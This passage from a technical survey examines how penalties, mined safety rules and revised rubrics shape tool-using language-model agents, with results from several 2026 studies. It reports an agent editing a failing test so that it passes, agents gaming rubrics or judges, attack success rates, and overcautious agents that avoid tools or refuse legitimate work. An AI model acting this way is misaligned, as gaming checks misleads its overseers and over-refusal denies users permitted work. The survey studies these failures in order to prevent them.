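The researchers used the estimate either to penalize an action during training when its estimate fell below a threshold, or to reject the action before it happened. An agent with the penalty as its only signal learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Agents also learned to keep to the path in a world where walking on grass spoils it. The method also helped in Sokoban, a puzzle in which pushing a box into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

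The threshold is hard to set. If the penalty applies too often, the agent can learn to end the episode early, and a high threshold for rejecting actions can stop it from learning the task. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that one threshold for all situations is too crude, and that a fixed time window misses actions that take a long time to reverse. If agents in a file assistant's recordings rename files but never rename them back, the method could also wrongly treat renaming as irreversible.

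### Have these penalties reached language-model agents?

Nobody appears to have trained a language-model agent with either relative reachability or learned reversibility. *Small agents should know what their tools do* mentions both as earlier work and observes that research on irreversible actions by language-model agents has mostly focused on evaluation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) used a penalty modelled on a generalisation of relative reachability to choose among a language model's proposed actions, without changing its weights.

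A simpler penalty on unintended changes has been part of such training, however. Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, built simulated environments in which they knew exactly what should be different once a task was done. They trained agents with GRPO and a reward based mainly on

$$R_{\text{goal}} = \frac{\text{required changes made correctly}}{\text{required changes} + U}$$

where $U$ is the size of all unexpected changes. Removing a folder counts for everything inside it. If a task requires three changes and the agent makes them but also overwrites one simple value, it earns 3/4. If it instead wipes out a folder with nine such values, it earns 3/12. The reward penalises a purge or a careless overwrite even if no rule mentions the tool.

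Training with this reward raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average success on a customer-service benchmark from 85.3% to 91.2%. The study didn't measure safety separately or test agents trained without the term for unexpected changes, so its results can't show how much more careful that term made the agents.

The reward needs a known target, which a designer can supply for synthetic tasks but rarely for records of real work. It compares only the start with the end, so an agent can do damage and repair it before finishing without losing any reward. Fei and colleagues point out that a matching final state also doesn't prove that anyone authorised the action. An agent that deletes the right three drafts without asking gets the full reward, so this default works best alongside a rule about confirmation.

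### How to tell if an agent has become too cautious

Under a strict default, giving up can earn more than doing harmless work. Suppose the file assistant must call `list_archive` three times to finish a task, and each unconfirmed call is penalized by 2. Finishing without asking earns 1 − 6 = −5, while doing nothing earns 0. An agent that rarely tries asking will learn to avoid the tool. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool use early in training can have this effect, because the agent stops exploring before it finds out when a tool helps. An agent that does learn to ask may ask before every call, since that always avoids the penalty.

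Developers can't detect either habit by counting safety violations, because both habits reduce the count. They need to test the agent on harmless tasks that it has permission to carry out. *AgentBoundary* (2026) records over-refusal when an agent fails such a task by refusing, stopping or avoiding a necessary action, even though a safe action was available. Ordinary mistakes count only if the rollout shows that the agent misjudged the risk or its permissions. The benchmark reports over-refusal separately from task success and unsafe behaviour, so a gain in one can't hide a loss in another.

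Developers could test whether an agent avoids new tools in particular by giving it the same harmless task with a familiar tool and with an equivalent tool that no rule matches. Suppose it lists a folder in 95% of attempts with the familiar tool and 40% with the new one. If it can use the new tool when told to, caution probably explains the difference.

Comparing how often an agent asks before harmful and harmless calls can reveal constant asking. An agent that asks before 95% of harmful calls and 90% of harmless ones has hardly learned to tell them apart. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives examples of when stopping to ask is justified, such as an irreversible action with serious consequences, or a request to "clean up my Gmail" that could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. The wording of the questions matters too. *InfoPO* (2026) separates questions about a specific missing detail, such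 as an order number, from generic ones like "Could you tell me more?" A rising share of generic questions during training suggests that the agent is asking to earn the reward rather than to learn the answer.

A small penalty for each needless question won't by itself stop the agent from asking. If the penalty is 0.3 for asking before calling `list_archive` and 2 for calling it without asking, the agent will still ask. The designer first has to classify the tool as harmless, which removes the larger penalty.

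## How are missing rules found in failed rollouts?

A default decides what an unmatched call earns until somebody writes a rule for it. Developers can learn which rules to write by examining rollouts in which something went wrong. This process, rule mining, has seven steps:

1. Flag harmful rollouts with a signal that doesn't depend on the rules. A program can compare the sandbox's files before and after each call, a separate model can judge the rollout, or a person can read it. The rules themselves can't do this, because a coverage gap is a harm that none of them matches.
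2. Describe the failure: which call caused it, in what context, and what the user lost.
3. Group failures that a single rule would prevent.
4. Check whether an existing rule already matches the harmful call. If one does, no rule is missing. The penalty may be too small or the training too short, and a second rule would only add a second penalty.
5. Draft a rule, including its exceptions.
6. Test the draft on harmful and harmless rollouts that nobody used to write it.
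7. Add the rule if the harm it prevents outweighs its false alarms. Otherwise revise or reject it.

Nobody seems to have taken safety rules for tool calls through all seven steps and then trained an agent on them with reinforcement learning. Some published systems mine rules and add them to an agent's instructions or to a guard. Others revise a reward during training, but they do this to improve the agent's answers rather than to make its actions safer.

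### The overwritten document

Suppose the file assistant moves a draft to the archive under a name that another document already has, and the move overwrites that document. The task score is 1 and the only rule covers `delete_file`, so the rollout earns the full reward. Comparing the files before and after the call shows that the other document's content no longer exists anywhere, so a rule against overwriting is missing.

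The designers write two drafts:

- **By tool name:** penalise `move_file` if the target name is taken and the user hasn't confirmed.
- **By capability class:** penalise any call labelled "destroy" if the user hasn't confirmed. The labelling function applies that label when a call leaves some content with no remaining copy.

They then try both on seven unused rollouts, none of which includes a confirmation.

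| What the agent does | Harmful? | Name rule | Class rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a report onto another report's name | Yes | Penalty | Penalty |
| Saves an empty version over a document | Yes | None | Penalty |
| Empties a folder with `purge_archive` | Yes | None | Penalty |
| Moves a document to a folder that another program clears at night | Yes | None | None |
| Moves a file to an unused name | No | None | None |
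| Moves a file onto an identical copy | No | Penalty | None |
| Rewrites a scratch file it made itself | No | None | Penalty |

The class rule catches three of the four harmful rollouts, and the name rule catches one. Each also raises one false alarm. The designers could remove the class rule's false alarm by exempting files that the agent created during the task. They would then need fresh rollouts for the next test, because they used these seven to shape the rule.

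The test set should contain harmless calls in realistic proportions, because they are far more common than harmful ones. If one harmful call is as bad as 40 needless questions, a rule that prevents three harmful calls is worth at most 120 false alarms. A small test can't rule out a high false alarm rate either. If a draft raises no false alarm in $n$ independent harmless rollouts, the upper limit on its rate $p$, with 95% confidence, comes from

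$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Designers therefore need about 300 harmless rollouts without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1%.

Either rule would change what the agent learns from the earlier group of four attempts. With a penalty of 1, overwriting earns 0, and the group's mean reward falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The advantage of overwriting falls from +1 to −0.58, while the average advantage of asking first rises from 0 to +0.58.

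### From 461 failures to 15 rules

In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) derived rules for a coding agent from failures that people had already reviewed. Each task combined ordinary work on a software project with one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a command that didn't exist. They used 461 failures from 282 tasks to write the rules and kept another 100 tasks for testing.

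In their example, a user asks the agent to fix a bug without changing the tests. The agent instead edits the failing test so that it passes. The resulting rule has five fields:

- **When:** the task requires a fix to the source code, and the test exposes the bug.
- **Do not:** change the test to get around the failure.
- **Unless:** the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test.
- **Instead:** fix the code and run the test again.
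- **Apply at:** the stages of changing the project and checking the result.

The "unless" field keeps the rule from blocking legitimate changes to tests. General terms replace project names and file paths only where this doesn't change when the rule applies. Two draft rules are merged if they restrict the same decision under equivalent conditions and prescribe the same safe response. A general rule can replace a specific one only if it doesn't restrict any additional legitimate work. The 461 failures produced 15 rules.

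The rules were extra instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In 300 runs without the rules and 300 with them, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share of completely successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But with the rules, the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which it never did without them.

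In 33 of the 100 tasks, abnormal behaviour occurred both with and without the rules. Some of these may be coverage gaps, but an agent can also fail to follow an instruction that applies. Therefore, as with SafeAudit's rules, results from a prompt don't carry over directly to a reward.

Dai and Wang required that draft rules not interfere with legitimate work, but they measured over-refusal only for the finished set. Testing each draft rule on harmless rollouts first could have shown which ones caused the refusals.

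### Automatic edits to an agent's safeguards

Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026) automated more of the process in *SHE*. Their system edits an agent's harness, the software around the model that manages its context, tools and permissions. It doesn't change the model's weights or use a training reward. The harness has four editable parts: a system prompt, a bank of safety rules, a memory of difficult failures, and a policy for tool use.

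Each round works as follows:

1. The agent attempts 15 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench under normal conditions and five kinds of attack. It does this twice, which gives 180 rollouts.
2. A language model diagnoses each safety failure by the kind of harm, the way the risk reached the agent, and what the agent did wrong.
3. The model decides which part of the harness was responsible. The memory receives a failure only if it persists for two rounds or comes back after an edit.
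4. The model proposes limited edits to that part and cites the rollouts that support them.
5. A validity check rejects edits that remove abilities unnecessarily, add restrictions without evidence, or improve safety only on the surface.
6. The system tests the edited harness and keeps it only if safety improves and usefulness doesn't fall.

If $H$ is the current harness and $H'$ the edited one, the last condition is

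$$S(H') > S(H) \quad\text{and}\quad U(H') \geq U(H)$$

where $S$ is the safety score and $U$ the usefulness score. The system passes rejected edits back to the model with the reason for rejection. Over 20 rounds, it accepted updates in only five.

The table shows the results on Agent-SafetyBench, including tests in which the researchers put one original part back into the final harness.

| Harness | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Unsafe behaviour without an attack |
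|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 34.6% | 38.7% | 42.9% |
| Original | 8.6% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| After the edits | 5.5% | 47.6% | 19.8% |
| Edited, original rules | 6.4% | 47.2% | 19.8% |
| Edited, original system prompt | 7.0% | 44.9% | 19.8% |
| Edited, original tool policy | 7.3% | 47.0% | 23.0% |
| Edited, original memory | 7.7% | 40.7% | 26.4% |

The original harness had already prevented most of the attacks. The edits prevented more, and they more than made up for the usefulness lost under the original harness. Putting back the original rules lost 0.9 of the 3.1 percentage points gained against attacks, the smallest loss for any of the four parts. The new rules therefore account for part of the gain, but we can't assign each part an exact share because the four losses add up to about twice the total gain, which means the parts must depend on one another.

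Qu and colleagues also tested the edited harness on AgentHarm, which was not used to make the edits. The harm score fell from 19.8% with the original harness to 9.8%, and the share of harmful requests the agent refused rose from 78.4% to 86.4%. AgentHarm's requests are malicious, so the result is little evidence that the edits prevent accidents like the overwritten document, where the user's request was innocent.

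Rule mining reproduces whatever notion of harm is used to flag failed rollouts. In one example, a user asks the agent to download the best note-taking app on a phone. The agent searches for apps and tries to install one, but a general policy blocks the installation. Qu and colleagues' system then adds a rule that allows recommendations but forbids installing apps for the user. The benchmark counts this installation as unsafe, but the user asked for a download, and another designer might only require confirmation.

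### Rules that are too narrow or too abstract

A rule drafted from one incident can easily describe that incident instead of the more general danger. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) saw this in *AIR* when a language model wrote rules for detecting harm. AIR is a run-time system that checks for harm after a tool call, has the agent repair what it can, and then writes a guard rule to block similar plans.

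People wrote the detection rules in the main experiments. In a separate test, GPT-5 wrote the rules and nobody corrected them. It worked from a description of the agent and its tools, three human-written rules, and examples of risky tasks.

| Agent | Rules | Tasks | Tasks in which harm occurred | Harm detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 25 | 750 | 557 | 84.6% |
| Does chores in a simulated home | 20 | 250 | 149 | 96.0% |
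| Uses a web browser | 25 | 210 | 44 | 88.6% |

One rule covered 30 coding tasks on average, but only about eight browser tasks. Xiao and colleagues attribute such differences to how similar the tasks are within a risk category. The number of rules needed therefore depends more on how varied the failures are than on how many there are.

Some rules were too narrow. A check for "put metal fork in microwave" would miss a metal spoon. Others were too abstract, such as "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which doesn't identify a particular action and leads to more false alarms. A rule against putting any metal object in a microwave would be broader than the first and more specific than the second. For the file assistant, a rule about one document's name would be too narrow, and a rule against "careless file handling" would be too abstract.

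Designers need to test a rule on different examples of the same danger to learn whether it is too narrow to be useful. AIR measures prevention by checking whether a new guard rule stops the same incident from recurring, and the rule about forks would pass that test. Designers could write a rule from incidents with forks and test it on spoons, or write one from `move_file` incidents and test it on other tools that overwrite files. They could also wait until a failure has occurred in two unrelated tasks before drafting a rule, unless the harm is severe.

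AIR's rules have another weakness with new tools. Each rule activates only when the agent calls the tool it names, even though its check is written in ordinary language. Class-based conditions avoid this problem. *RePolicy* (2026) takes a step towards them by organising a guard's safety policies by the agent's operation and pairing each training rollout with a policy that applies to it.

The human-written rules raised no false alarms in 50 harmless household tasks. By the formula above, the true rate could still be about 6%.

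### Changing the reward while the agent trains

Developers can either stop training to add a rule or revise the reward while training continues. Revising it during training catches failures that appear only once the agent has improved, but it changes what the agent is learning to do. Three recent methods revise rubrics during reinforcement learning, where a rubric is a weighted list of written criteria that a judge model uses to score each answer. All three use versions of GRPO, and their main results concern answer quality, not the safety of tool calls.

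*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the history of the training run to decide how to change the rubric. A model examines each rollout for signs that the agent is exploiting the rubric and for flaws in the criteria. It then summarises the batch, looks up recent summaries and similar past problems, and revises the rubric. It can add, delete, reword, reweight, merge or split criteria, raise the standard once the agent has mastered the easier ones, or leave the rubric unchanged.

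This work runs in the background, so the rubric that scores an answer is at most one version out of date. AMARIS improved task quality, scoring 2.8 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) keeps the criteria fixed during each stage of training and revises them between stages. A revision can clarify a criterion but can't change what it originally required, and it must improve agreement with a panel of reference judges on held-out answers. The gain was again in task quality, with accuracy on PubMedQA (a test of questions about medical research) 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than under ordinary GRPO with an unchanged judge.

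HarnessRL, by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), first diagnoses why a criterion isn't helping. If no answer meets it, the system gives the model hints or examples. If every answer meets it, the system may use that task less often. If the criterion rewards answers that aren't better, the system revises the rubric. HarnessRL again improved quality, beating the strongest alternatives by 2.8 to 3.1 points on average across five kinds of task.

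A coverage gap resembles the last of these problems, because a harmful rollout earns as much as a careful one. HarnessRL tests a proposed fix by rescoring the answers it has already recorded:

$$\Delta = \bar{r}(Y, c) - \bar{r}(Y, c')$$

Here $Y$ is the recorded group of answers, $c$ is the old rubric, $c'$ is the new one, and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. The fix must lower the average reward by more than regrading the same answers normally would, but not by too much. In the four-attempt example, the new rule lowers the average reward from 0.5 to 0.25, so $\Delta$ is 0.25.

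The revised criterion must also distinguish between answers in the same group, which matters when designers add a rule late. If the file assistant already overwrites a document in all four attempts, a new penalty lowers all four rewards equally, so the advantages stay at 0. The designers would first have to get some careful attempts, for example by adding a hint to the task, as HarnessRL does when no answer meets a criterion.

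Changing the reward also makes training progress harder to track. In the example, the average reward halves when developers add the rule, although the agent hasn't become worse. Developers need a fixed test with its own labels to see whether the agent is improving. They also have to score all attempts in a group under the same version of the rules. Otherwise, an attempt can get a higher advantage just because an older version scored it.

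Rubric revisions can also undo earlier ones. When HarnessRL ran without its memory and its test of each change, 22.3% of accepted rubric changes reversed a recent one at the end of training, compared with 1.6% when it had both.

Rules mined in one training run may be less effective when a new agent is trained on the finished list. Fan and Yoon trained new models with the final rubrics from their method, and these models got only 5.0% of the full method's improvement on one medical benchmark and 20.7% on another. Each result comes from a single training run. The full method adjusted the rubric to the model's current mistakes, so a rubric suited to the end of training may be a poor guide at the start. A fixed list of safety penalties might not have this problem, since overwriting a document is harmful at any stage of training.

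### When to retire a rule

Rule sets grow if developers add a rule after every failure. Merging rules, as in AgentGuard, helps limit this growth, which may also slow on its own when new failures resemble old ones. Xiao and colleagues found that one rule could typically cover a cluster of similar tasks, but a different kind of danger usually needed its own rule.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, remove criteria as well as adding them. Their system, RuHarness, uses a rubric to decide how to improve an agent's harness. It doesn't change the model's weights. A new criterion has to pass through several stages:

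- A first check rejects criteria that rarely apply, find nothing wrong in failed attempts, or flag successes and failures alike.
- A criterion that passes is on probation until it proves useful for explaining failures.
- It then becomes active. The ten most useful active criteria guide the next changes to the harness.
- An active criterion becomes dormant when its failure stops appearing, and can become active again if the failure returns.
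- The system retires criteria that remain uninformative.

On held-out tasks, RuHarness averaged 53.7%, compared with 49.2% for the best alternative. These tasks tested research, programming, mathematics and office work, so the result concerns task quality. Freezing the initial rubric lowered the average to 44.4%, slightly below the 45.8% achieved without any rubric. Using every criterion in the pool instead of the top ten gave 49.0%.

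A safety reward would need two changes to this scheme. First, the designers would have to compare harmful rollouts with harmless ones. RuHarness judges a criterion by how well it separates successful tasks from failed ones, so a good rule about leaks might look useless, because the file assistant can finish its task and still leak the payroll file.

Second, designers shouldn't remove a penalty just because the agent no longer triggers it. The penalty may be the reason the harm stopped, and the agent could relearn the harmful action once it is no longer penalized. In RuHarness, a dormant criterion stops guiding edits, but the improved harness stays in place. A penalty that never applies doesn't lower the reward, so designers can usually keep it. They have better reason to remove a rule that raises many false alarms or that a broader rule fully covers.

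### Failures that no detector flags

All of these methods can miss failures that their detectors don't cover. Comparing files reveals an overwritten document but not a leaked one, since the payroll file is still there after the agent emails it. Suppose 70 of 100 harmful rollouts destroy files and 30 leak data. Perfect rules for the first group would bring the measured gap to zero but still miss 30% of the harmful rollouts. The problem is worse for the class rule for the overwritten document, because it uses the same file comparison as the detector that flagged the failure, so both would miss the document that disappears overnight.

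RuHarness looks for new criteria only in failed attempts, so it would miss the payroll leak if the task itself succeeded. AMARIS partly addresses this problem by examining answers that earned high scores as well as those that failed.

Using two different detectors helps and gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose a comparison of files flags 60 harmful rollouts and a judge model flags 50, with 40 flagged by both. If the detectors work independently, the estimated total is

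$$\frac{60 \times 50}{40} = 75$$

Together the two detectors found 70, so about five remain. This estimate is too low when detectors miss the same subtle cases, as they often do. People should therefore also read a random sample of the rollouts that neither detector flagged. This can reveal harm that every detector misses, whereas the Good-Turing estimate relies on failures that someone has already found.

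### Edits that satisfy only the evaluator

A new rule can improve the measured result without reducing harm. In the simplest case, the rule penalises every tool call, and the agent may then do nothing. SHE's condition on usefulness and a test on harmless rollouts both guard against this. A less obvious case is a rule that improves the result because of a judge's mistakes.

Fan and Yoon tested for such mistakes by taking 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and removing the information or action that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived, but the judge gave credit to an answer that only mentioned differences between regions.

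A grader could make the equivalent mistake with a rule about confirmation by accepting "I will be careful with your files" as a question to the user. MetaRubric therefore scores each criterion on whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, and then uses the lowest of the three scores. For a tool-using agent, a program can often replace this judgement by checking the record for a question to the user and the user's reply.

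A similar concern applies to SHE's main results on Agent-SafetyBench. GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and judged the rollouts, so the system could have learned to satisfy GPT-5.5's particular standard of safety. This is less likely because the harness also improved on AgentHarm, where a different model was the judge, and because successful attacks fell to 4.3% when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the edits instead. With those edits, however, the agent completed fewer tasks than with GPT-5.5's.

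RuHarness hides the outcome of a task from the model that checks the criteria, so the model can't just mark failed attempts as violations. It also uses separate validation tasks to choose between edits. SHE chose its edits on the same 15 tasks that had prompted them and kept the other 185 for the final evaluation. For HarnessRL, people reviewed a sample of accepted rubric changes and judged that 82.5% addressed the problem they were meant to fix. A developer who mines safety rules could have people review every rule, since the lists are short.

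### Training on repaired failures

Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, skip the rules. Their method, FATE, trains an agent on corrected versions of its own failures:

1. The agent attempts tasks, and automatic verifiers flag attempts that were unsafe, unhelpful, needlessly cautious or invalid.
2. The same agent sees each failed attempt with the verifier's feedback and writes several possible repairs.
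3. For tasks that a program can run, the system resets the environment and carries out each repair. The verifiers then score it for safety, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusals, and valid use of tools.
4. The system drops repairs that fall below a minimum on any of the last three scores. It also drops a repair if another is at least as good on every score and better on one.
5. The agent first learns to imitate the best remaining repairs. It then trains by reinforcement learning on new repairs, with a reward based on the same four scores.

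After two rounds, the share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen3-8B in AgentDojo fell from 81.2% to 54.0%. The agent completed the user's task in 39.2% of attacked cases, up from 13.2%. On AgentHarm, it complied with 12.5% of harmful requests, down from 71.9%. The agent's weights changed here, unlike in the SHE, AIR and AgentGuard results.

Without the second round of scoring, which checked the repairs, 62.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent complied with 28.1% of harmful requests. The check was important because an agent that failed once will often write a repair that is also unsafe or that just refuses the task.

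In the case of the overwritten document, a repaired rollout might check whether the name is taken and choose another one. This shows the agent what to do instead of only discouraging what it did, as a penalty would. FATE also doesn't need anyone to decide how broad a rule should be. But the agent may learn to check names only when it uses `move_file`, just as EffectWorld's models learned to ask before using particular office tools. A written rule is easier to inspect, and developers can reuse it in a guard or to train another agent.

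FATE doesn't solve the detection problem either. If the verifier checks only that the draft has left its folder, it counts the overwritten document as a success, and FATE has nothing to repair. Developers could combine the two approaches by adding mined rules to the verifier, which would then flag more failures for the agent to repair.
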